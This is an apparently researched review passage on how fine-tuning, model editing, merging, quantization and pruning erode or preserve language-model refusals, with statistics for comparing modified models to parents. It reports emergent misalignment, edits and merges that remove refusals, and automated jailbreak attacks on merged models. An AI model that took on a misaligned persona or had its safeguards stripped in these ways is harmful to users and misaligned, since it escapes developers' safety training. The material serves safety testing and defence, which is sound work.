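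OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the cause inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They then looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The one that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, in quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

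The researchers then changed the feature's activity directly. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and turning it down in misaligned models reduced such answers. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to misalignment. The feature's activity also helped to distinguish misaligned models from others. However, its name remains an interpretation, and other features also contributed.

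The fine-tuning loss rewards a model for reproducing the bad code or bad advice in its training examples. The model can make such answers more probable by learning something specific about code, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad answers generally. The general change may be easier for training to find because the model has already learned many such characters in pretraining. Nothing in the loss confines that change to the fine-tuning task.

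Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on the removal of earlier safeguards, since OpenAI also found it in models that had received no safety training. Forgetting and shallow openings can't explain that result, because both require the model to have had safety behaviour in the first place. Measuring only how often a model complies with harmful requests may miss the problem entirely, as emergent misalignment can appear in answers to harmless ones.

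## How weight edits, merging and compression change safety behaviour

Weight edits, merging and compression calculate new weights directly from the old ones, unlike fine-tuning. The usual calculations don't take refusals into account, so the modified model may no longer refuse requests that the original refused.

### Correcting a stored fact

Suppose a company has a new chief executive and its model still gives the old one's name. Retraining a whole model for one fact is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit the fact directly. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They had found that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on a few modules in its middle layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes the company's name, the first half of one of these modules produces a list of numbers called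 the key, k. A grid of weights, W, then turns the key into another list, Wk, called the value, which encodes what the model has stored about the company.

ROME finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer, then replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the model currently retrieves. C is a table of how keys vary together in a large sample of ordinary text, and it steers the change away from directions common in that text. The denominator scales the change so that the new grid turns k into exactly v. The update is called rank-one because two lists of numbers determine all of it, even though it may alter every weight in the grid. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives a simpler version without C.

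The same formula shows where side effects come from. For any other key q, the retrieved value changes by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with the edited key k. If it is zero, the edit has no effect on q, and if it is 0.6, q receives 60% of the change intended for k. An edit should therefore affect related subjects most.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues found roughly this pattern in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024). They made a single ROME edit to Llama-2-7b-chat, then asked it harmful questions on the edit's topic and on other topics. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical.

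| Topic of the edit | Unethical answers, same topic | Unethical answers, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons technology | 35.3% → 74.3% | 26.4% → 28.5% |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5% → 67.3% | 38.7% → 37.3% |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1% → 66.0% | 30.4% → 34.5% |
| Hate speech | 24.6% → 53.4% | 35.4% → 38.1% |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7% → 52.5% | 33.3% → 35.4% |
| Controlling learners' thoughts | 30.7% → 38.4% | 24.3% → 29.1% |

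One of the edits barely changed the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (46.86% before and 46.82% after), so a test of general ability would not have revealed the damage.

These figures are weak evidence about the chief executive edit, though. Hazra and colleagues describe their edits as accurate but sensitive information, and the answers they inserted were unethical. Such an edit could well spread to neighbouring questions when a change of job title would not. The results also varied between models. On average, 33% of the smaller Llama's answers changed from ethical to unethical, compared with 19% for a Gemma model and 13% for both the larger Llama and a Mistral model. Some answers changed the other way, so Mistral's overall share of unethical answers rose only from 30.0% to 32.8%.

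The evidence on editing ordinary facts comes from studies that made many edits in a row. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several editing methods on Llama 2, Mistral and other models, using two standard sets of facts. With most methods, general ability declined within 20 edits. Safety scores fell somewhat after a few dozen edits, even in models trained to follow instructions.

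Li and colleagues measured safety with ToxiGen, which they used to test whether a model can tell toxic text from harmless text, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Neither measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Many methods' scores also rose again at 100 edits, which is hard to interpret as a recovery of safety. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested replied to everything with empty strings or random characters, so they would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

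Newer editing methods are designed to limit the damage. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) takes a sample of keys for knowledge that the editor wants to keep and restricts every edit to directions at right angles to those keys, so the overlap in the formula above is zero for everything in the sample. This guarantee is mathematically sound but covers only the sample, so the method does not protect refusals unless the sample also includes the keys that harmful requests produce.

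Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit with up to 10,000 edits, compared with 3,000 in the original work. They used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so models lose marks for both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Llama3-8B began with the best score of four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, when its score fell sharply to the level of the others. Two of the others, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, date from before developers routinely trained models to refuse, so they had little refusal behaviour for the edits to damage.

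The fall probably reflects general breakdown more than a specific loss of safety. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score on a reading test dropped from over 0.8 to under 0.1, and the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the incoherence came from the edits or from a fault in the published code. A combined XSTest score also doesn't show whether the model began refusing too little or too much.

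A few harmless corrections therefore seem unlikely to affect a model's refusals much, although few studies have tested this directly. Thousands of edits can destroy refusals along with the model's other abilities. Earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that small edits can also remove refusals deliberately.

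### Adding models together

Merging needs no examples at all. The simplest general recipe is task arithmetic:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ is a starting model, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fine-tuned copies of it, say for mathematics and for code. Each bracket, called a task vector, is the change that fine-tuning made to every weight. The coefficients λ set how much of each change goes into the merge. With two copies and both coefficients at 0.5, the merge is their average. Popular variants adjust the changes before merging. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where fine-tuning moved the same weight in opposite directions in different copies, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

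It isn't obvious that adding weights should produce a working model. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, it works mainly because the copies share a starting point. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so the copies stay in one connected region where the loss is low. For two trained models and a loss ℓ that curves no more sharply than some constant M, they give the bound

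ℓ(average) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (M/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The closer the two models are, the less performance their average can lose, but this bound covers only what ℓ measures. If ℓ is the error on mathematics and code, a merged model can satisfy the bound and still answer requests that both original models refused.

Merging two acceptable models can produce a less safe one in at least two ways. First, their changes can add up. Suppose the parent model keeps refusing harmful requests as long as its weights move no more than 5 units in some harmful direction, and the mathematics and code copies have each moved 3. Both copies still refuse. Adding both changes in full, with coefficients of 1, moves the weights 6 units and exceeds the limit, while averaging the copies moves them only 3. Second, merging can dilute safety training. Suppose a safety-trained assistant is averaged with a mathematics model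 that was built on the same pretrained weights without safety training, and that may have been harmless when used only for calculation. The average contains only half of the change that safety training made.

Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging skills into an aligned model without regard to safety made it less safe, and that a single misaligned model could dominate the merged model's behaviour. They proposed adding synthetic safety data to the merging process so that it optimised for refusals as well as skills. They measured safety by running an automatic classifier on answers to a fixed list of prompts.

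### What newer tests of merges found

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *When Skills Meet Safety* that the effect of merging on safety depends heavily on the parent model. They made 120 merges from three safety-trained parents, using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1. Each merge added either a mathematics skill or a public copy of the parent with its refusals removed. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful compliance only if two automatic judges both rated it unsafe.

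Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% and 17% of the requests before merging. Adding mathematics lowered these rates to as little as 9% and 7%, but Ma and colleagues traced most of this apparent improvement to how the judges scored requests about copyrighted text. Adding the refusal-removed copy raised the rates to as much as 61% and 54%. The third parent, Mistral-7B, already complied with 48% of the requests, and the two additions were almost equally harmful, raising the rate to between 51% and 65%. Adding a harmless mathematics skill therefore made the weakly aligned parent somewhat less safe, but apparently not the two stronger ones.

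The merging method hardly mattered, since results for the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The components being merged mattered more, even when none was openly unsafe. In a further test on Qwen, adding a coding skill raised the harmful-compliance rate from 20% to 24%, and adding general instruction training on Alpaca raised it to 28%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on Alpaca steadily moves weights in a harmful direction, because merging carries over that movement along with the other weight changes.

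Ma and colleagues then used 50 of the requests in an automated attack that searched for wording to get past each model's refusals. The two sets of merges had looked about equally safe before the attack. Under it, the compliance rate of Qwen's mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while Llama's stayed at 12% or less. The unmerged Qwen complied with 48% of requests under the same attack, so its merges had inherited the weakness. Under a different attack, a merge made from Gemma-2-9B complied with 60% of requests and its parent with 64%. A team that attacks only its merged model could easily conclude that merging caused a weakness the parent already had.

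Ma and colleagues tried to spot dangerous ingredients before merging by measuring how much of a task vector lies in the directions linked to refusal. Copies stripped of refusals by one particular method scored 0.99 out of 1, while ordinary skills scored about 0.001. However, another uncensored model, made by training, also scored 0.001, and merging it raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 47%. A high score is therefore a good reason to reject an ingredient, but a low score does not show that it is safe.

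### Merging with a limit on lost alignment

Some methods make safety part of the merging calculation. (SafeMERGE, which combines layers of a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one, belongs with the repair methods.) AlignMerge, which Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, looks for the change δ to an aligned model θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

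Σₖ λₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖²_G + a‖Pδ‖²_F + b[max(0, A_min − A(θ + δ))]²

Δₖ is the difference between the kth specialist model and θ, so the first term keeps the merge close to the specialists. G weights each direction by how strongly the model's predictions change when θ moves along it. In a small example from Roy and colleagues, the penalty for a step in a sensitive direction is nine times the penalty for an equal step in an insensitive one. The second term adds a penalty for movement in directions that matter to alignment, which P selects and F weights. The third term is zero as long as an alignment score A stays above a chosen minimum, and grows quickly once A falls below it. If a and b are both zero, the second and third terms vanish and the solution is the ordinary weighted average of the specialists.

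The alignment score measures how cleanly the model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Roy and colleagues report that across five model families AlignMerge improved this score, lowered toxicity and scored better with an automatic judge of alignment than several other merging methods. It also matched or beat the best specialist at reasoning and following instructions. The better alignment score is weak evidence because the method optimises that score directly. The toxicity and judge results are more persuasive. However, the method still depends on an aligned starting model, which Ma and colleagues' results for Mistral show isn't guaranteed, and on a measure of alignment that captures what users care about.

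### Is the public base model a safety floor?

People also merge an assistant with the pretrained base model it came from. Preference training and similar steps tend to make a model overconfident, and mixing some of the base model back in can partly undo this. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged the base and assistant versions of Google's Gemma-3-12B. An even mix answered 44.1% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the assistant, and its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

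Merging an assistant model with its base model gives up some of the assistant's safety training. Hu and colleagues argue that publishing such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, which has no safety training. They reason that the merge keeps at least some of the assistant's safety training, so it must be at least as safe as the base.

Their own measurements only partly support this. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, where higher is safer, and all nine merges scored slightly lower, between 57.8 and 59.3. Those gaps are small and could be noise. The results for Gemma raise a more serious difficulty:

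| Share of the assistant in the merge | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2% |
| 1 (assistant) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1% |

At a share of 0.9, the merge follows instructions almost as well as the assistant but loses about two thirds of the assistant's gain on ToxiGen. At 0.5, it is no safer than the base on ToxiGen, but it follows instructions more than twice as often as the base and scores 43.0% on difficult mathematics, compared with the base's 16.3%.

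A merged model could refuse harmful requests more often than its base model and still be more dangerous, because harm depends on both how often a model complies and how often its answers are usable. Base models tend to continue a text when the user wants them to carry out a task, so they give poor help with harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, a base model that complies with 70% of harmful requests and gives a usable answer to one in five of those provides usable help 14% of the time. A merged model that complies with only 50% but gives a usable answer to three in five of those provides it 30% of the time. Hu and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and their instruction test covers things like length and format, which may not predict how well a model would carry out a harmful task.

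A weaker version of the argument still holds. Someone who wants a competent model without safety training could fine-tune the public base to follow instructions, so a merge may only save that person some work, and the risk it adds depends on how much. The comparison with the base is irrelevant for ordinary users, who would otherwise have used the assistant. Hu and colleagues urge anyone who uses such a merge to test its safety thoroughly first.

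### Storing weights with fewer bits

Compression isn't meant to change what a model does, only what it costs to run. In quantization, the simplest method replaces each weight w with the nearest point on an evenly spaced scale:

ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits per weight and s is the distance between neighbouring points. No weight moves by more than s/2, and if the errors are spread evenly, their standard deviation is s/√12. For a block of weights between −0.06 and 0.06, the formula gives these values:

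| Bits per weight | Points on the scale | Distance between points | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.008 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.017 | 0.0049 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0115 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the error, so the last few removed add the most. One unusually large weight can increase the error as much as losing several bits. If a single weight in the block were 0.6, the scale would have to stretch from −0.6 to 0.6, and every error would be ten times as large. Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale, or treat the large weights separately. As a result, two models labelled "4-bit" can differ from their parent by quite different amounts.

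In the noise experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, safety held up at a standard deviation of 0.003. The 8-bit error in this example is more than twenty times smaller, which suggests that any loss of safety should be negligible. The 4-bit error is only a little below 0.003, and the 3-bit and 2-bit errors are above it. If safety has a basin with a steep edge, as Peng and colleagues found, a model could change very little with the first reductions in precision and then lose its refusals over the next bit or two.

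This prediction comes from noise experiments rather than measurements of quantized models, so quantization could affect safety more or less than predicted. Rounding errors depend on the weights, so they may not affect safety as random noise does. Many quantization methods also choose how to round by keeping the compressed model's output close to the original's on a sample of text. This should protect behaviour that appears in the sample, but if the sample contains no harmful requests, the method doesn't check whether the model's responses to them change.

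Small errors should show up first where the model was already undecided. Suppose compression lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 0.5. If the parent refused a request 99.3% of the time, the compressed model still refuses it 98.9% of the time, but if the parent refused it 62% of the time, the compressed model refuses it only 50% of the time. A test of blatantly harmful requests could therefore find no difference between the two models even though their responses to borderline requests differed noticeably.

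### Removing weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero so that a computer can skip them. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. A common improvement multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal that reaches it on a sample of text, and removes the weights with the lowest products. This method can remove a large weight that receives a weak signal before a small weight that receives a strong one.

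Pruning threatens refusals more directly than mild rounding because it deletes some weights. Wei and colleagues destroyed a Llama 2 model's refusals by removing only about 3% of its weights, but they had searched for those weights deliberately, unlike ordinary pruning. Still, if the sample used to score weights consists of encyclopedia articles and code, weights that are active mainly during refusals may score low and be among the first removed. Adding harmful requests and proper refusals to the sample would raise those scores and make the weights less likely to be removed.

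Earlier modifications also affect how much a model can be compressed before it becomes unsafe. A parent model well inside its safety basin may show no visible change after 4-bit rounding, while a merge of several fine-tuned copies may start so much closer to the edge that the same rounding pushes it out. A safety test of the full-precision merge would then not show whether the compressed version people download is safe.

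## How to test a modified model

A single safety score doesn't show how a modification has changed a model. If a hospital's fine-tuned model answers 8% of harmful requests, the hospital can't tell what the fine-tuning did until it knows how many the parent answers under the same conditions. A sound test is therefore a comparison, and it has six steps:

1. Identify the parent, and obtain the exact version of the modified model that people will use. For a compressed merge, that means the compressed file, compared with each of the models that went into it.
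2. Give the parent and the modified model the same prompts, with the same system prompt, settings and length limit, and preferably on the same server.
3. Score harmful compliance, over-refusal, general ability and coherence separately.
4. Repeat the test several times and, where possible, repeat the modification too.
5. Have people check a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
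6. Test the complete product with the settings its users will have.

These steps measure how a model behaves in its current form. They don't measure what an attacker could turn it into, which OpenAI tested for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent shows the total effect of the fine-tuning, but not which part of the data caused it. To isolate the effect of questionable data, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends fine-tuning the parent twice, once with that data and once without it, using the same amount of data and the same settings.

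Kaplan trained copies of two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions, giving some copies correct answers and others subtly harmful ones. Even the copies trained on correct answers refused fewer harmful requests than their parents, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen when it answered without reasoning first. Both figures are rough because Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests and had not planned this comparison in advance. Someone who compared the copies trained on harmful answers only with their parents would have attributed the whole drop in refusals to the bad advice.

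He also ran every model twice and compared the two runs, since any difference between them is noise. On questions about whether the model would seek resources or influence beyond its task, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the parent and the modified model should run on the same server.

### How much a score varies by chance

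A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this randomness and other small details affect a safety score. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on the Alpaca or Dolly dataset, and saved 150 versions during training. They tested these versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer gave substantial help.

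Scores varied across five tests of the same model, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. When a user asked a fine-tuned Llama for abuse aimed at Asian students, it scolded the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another.

The fine-tuning also introduced variation. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's harmful-compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. All five copies answered the same 440 requests, so a longer list of requests would not have removed this variation. A researcher who trained one copy with a protective method and one without could easily mistake a gap this size for a benefit of the method.

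Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful-compliance rate of the fine-tuned Llamas but had no clear effect on the Mistrals. Results are easier to repeat at zero, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against testing there unless people will use the model at that setting, because temperature changes the behaviour under test. A model that answers a certain harmful request 40% of the time at its normal temperature may refuse it every time at zero. Miller suggests asking each question several times at the normal temperature and averaging the scores.

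*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing each request in only one wording understates how much a model's safety varies with the wording.

### What counts as a failure

The automatic judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, which *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses alongside a model that scores harmfulness. As in Wei and colleagues' experiments, any answer without one of the phrases counts as a failure, even a string of random characters.

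Phrase lists and harm classifiers disagree fairly often. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a phrase list with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. They disagreed on 9,653, or about 11%. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases, but Llama Guard rated it safe. Such an answer could be harmless general information, a misunderstanding or nonsense, so a test should record refusal and harm separately.

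It should also record whether the answer makes sense. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to some reference model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | the text before it))

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* counts a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50. A perplexity of 50 means that the original model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. This measure catches jumbled text but can miss repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

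*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* shows that the coherence of a fine-tuned model's replies matters a great deal when testing its safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, then tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, or BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, sometimes replied to harmful requests in the same format, with a single letter or the word "FALSE".

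Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27% to 49% after training on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that Llama Guard had misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety. They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score.

Models sometimes give no answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B had harmful-answer rates of 18.3% and 14.5% in two tests, while two other small reasoning models had rates above 53%. However, the tests recorded answers from VibeThinker for only 63.8% and 82.1% of the requests. A missing answer isn't a refusal, since the model might have complied if it had finished. Fine-tuning can also cause missing answers. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan's reasoning model almost never ran out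 of space, but after training on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions.

Even a coherent answer that complies may do little harm. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama and a fine-tuned Mistral for insults to use against a relative, and the judge marked both answers as compliant. Llama's answer was a harmless sentence about the economy, which a toxicity classifier scored at 0.04 out of 1, while Mistral's was a list of insults that scored 0.90.

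Testing for over-refusal requires separate prompts, such as the 250 harmless ones in XSTest. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is a poor substitute for measuring harm directly. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of four models on Chinese safety questions, found that refusal rates alone did not explain which models were safer.

A test for emergent misalignment needs open-ended questions on several subjects, with a separate score for each. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen entirely on harmful medical advice and asked it questions on seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall score changed by no more than the noise, but the share of acceptable answers about the model's own interests fell by about 18 percentage points.

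### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a parent answers 15 of 300 harmful requests, or 5%, and the modified model answers 24, or 8%. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that the tester could have asked. The standard error, which describes how far a rate p from n questions typically lies from the true rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 1.26 percentage points for the parent and 1.57 for the modified model. If the two models had answered separate sets of 300 requests, the standard error of the difference would be

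√(1.26² + 1.57²) = 2.01

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimated increase is 3 points, plus or minus 3.9. The true change could be anything from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 6.9. The result is compatible with both no change and a harmful-compliance rate that has more than doubled. A test of this size would fail to detect a true rise from 5% to 8% about two times in three.

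If both models answer the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request. Score each request +1 if only the modified model complied, −1 if only the parent did, and 0 if they behaved alike. The average of these scores, d, is still 3 points, but its standard error is now

SE = √(variance of d / n)

Requests on which the models behave alike contribute almost nothing to the variance. The more often the same requests defeat both models, the narrower the interval becomes:

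| Both models complied | Only the modified model complied | Only the parent complied | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 23 | 14 | −1.0 to 7.0 points |
| 8 requests | 16 | 7 | −0.1 to 6.1 points |
| 12 requests | 12 | 3 | 0.5 to 5.5 points |
| 15 requests | 9 | 0 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |

All four rows have the same rates of 5% and 8%. In the first, the models fail on almost entirely different requests, so pairing gains nothing. In the third, the interval excludes zero. With so few disagreements, the formula is only approximate and an exact test is safer. By that test, if neither model were really worse, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. A modified model shares most of its weights or training with its parent, so the two will often fail on the same requests and pairing should usually help.

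More prompts help in either case. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. To find how many a test needs, Miller gives a formula that, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. In this example, detecting a 3-point rise takes about 1,060 prompts if each model gets its own set, or about 430 if the models share prompts and overlap as in the third row. Even with pairing, the smallest change that Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. In one comparison, refusals fell by about 9 points after training on correct advice, which he could not distinguish from noise.

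The prompts also have to be reasonably independent. Sending 300 requests in four wordings each gives less information than sending 1,200 different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between rewordings increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. Treating each request and all its wordings as one unit corrects for this.

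Testing several versions of a model raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer compares five unchanged versions with the parent, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to correct for this while keeping the benefit of pairing. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does most of these calculations, and *SafeTune* (2026) describes a library for auditing and repairing safety drift in fine-tuned models.

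When a test finds no difference, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change it could have missed. "We found no increase, and can rule out one of more than 4 points" is much more useful to a buyer than "safety was unaffected".

### Does benign fine-tuning always weaken safety?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results make it hard to claim that it always does. For four of their datasets, they reported the harmful-answer rate of whichever version did best on the task it had been trained for. Llama Guard was the judge:

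| Training data | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC (multiple choice) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. However, seven of the 16 changes are too small to distinguish from zero using the unpaired formula, even with 1,840 prompts. The other nine are five increases and four decreases. Four of the five increases followed training on ARC or BoolQ, where one-word replies may have caused judging errors. Three of the four decreases are for Qwen-4B, which had by far the highest initial rate and so the most room to improve.

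Harmfulness also varied with the length of training, generally rising during the first one or two passes through the data and then falling. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as harmful as before training, and only Llama-1B was more harmful on average. The last version usually did best on its task, so a developer would be most likely to release it. An experiment that stops after one pass could therefore overstate the harmfulness of the released model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

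The choice of prompts or judge could reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B was clearly safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts that the researchers selected for obviously harmful intent. When they trained Llama-1B on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful after the fifth pass than after the first, but a judge that measured compliance found that the model was answering more of the requests.

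Fraser and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later study, had found results much closer to the original claim. Both of their open-weight models became substantially more compliant on both datasets with every seed, and compliance then stayed high or kept rising over five passes. Their study measured compliance rather than harm and used different training settings. Llama-1B, the only model in both studies, got worse in both, so the results conflict less than they first appear.

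A control in the same study also suggests that the effect is real. Llama-1B answered the questions in Alpaca and Dolly itself and was then fine-tuned on its own answers. It lost far less safety than it did when trained on the original answers. Most of the damage therefore comes from answers whose content or style is new to the model, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The evidence supports the claim that benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals, sometimes severely, but not that it always does. A claim about a particular model is hard to interpret unless it specifies the dataset, the length of training, the test prompts and the judge. Some published increases in harmful responses, especially for models trained to give very short answers, may be partly due to measurement error.

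### What people notice that automatic judges miss

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still measure change if it makes the same mistakes on both models, because the errors cancel in the comparison. But fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and the judge's errors may change with it. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, for example, Llama Guard's mistakes on the one-letter replies affected only the fine-tuned models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also cites evidence that apologetic or wordy phrasing can sway a judge. A modified model that apologises less than its parent could look less safe even if its answers were no more harmful.

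Having people label the same answers shows what kinds of mistakes automated judges make. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four judges, agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it called a harmful answer safe.

The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) also erred mostly by missing harm. Two safety experts labelled 270 answers, and the judge missed 26 that contained subtle harm. The study reports this as a miss rate of 9.6%, calculated from all 270 answers. The judge missed about 13% of the answers the experts considered harmful.

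Automatic judges can also mistake safe answers for harmful ones when the text is unusual. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people found only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. The sample was hard because it excluded every answer that the first judge had labelled safe. Still, the results show that agreement between several judges can't replace a human check.

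Percentages of agreement can also flatter a judge. If 8% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, two automatic judges agreed on whether the model had complied unsafely in 95.2% of 250 answers, but their kappa was only 0.67. On a separate sample of 185 answers, the kappa between the main judge and a person was 0.86.

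Human reviewers should check answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 24 of a modified model's 300 answers. Reviewers read all 24 and decide that 20 are harmful. They also read a random 60 of the other 276 and find one harmful answer. This suggests about 4.6 harmful answers among the 276, for a corrected rate of about 8.2% across all 300. That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single harmful answer in the sample, and the 276 could plausibly contain anywhere from one harmful answer to about 25. If the reviewers had read only the flagged answers, they would have reported 6.7% and had no estimate of how many harmful answers the judge missed.

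Narrowing that uncertainty takes a lot of reading. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, checking all 600 answers from a parent and a modified model takes 40 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. Larger projects also need to train and supervise labellers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 2,370 answers labelled by its own researchers and another 4,272 labelled by hired workers. Each hired worker had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers checked 90 pieces of their work.

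Human reviewers also make mistakes. The two experts who labelled the 270 answers agreed with a kappa of 0.69, so a single reviewer's labels would have been noticeably less reliable than the figures suggest. A small business could reasonably use an automatic judge for most answers and have its reviewers check flagged answers, a random sample of the rest, and answers on any subject where a mistake would be especially serious.

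### Testing the complete product

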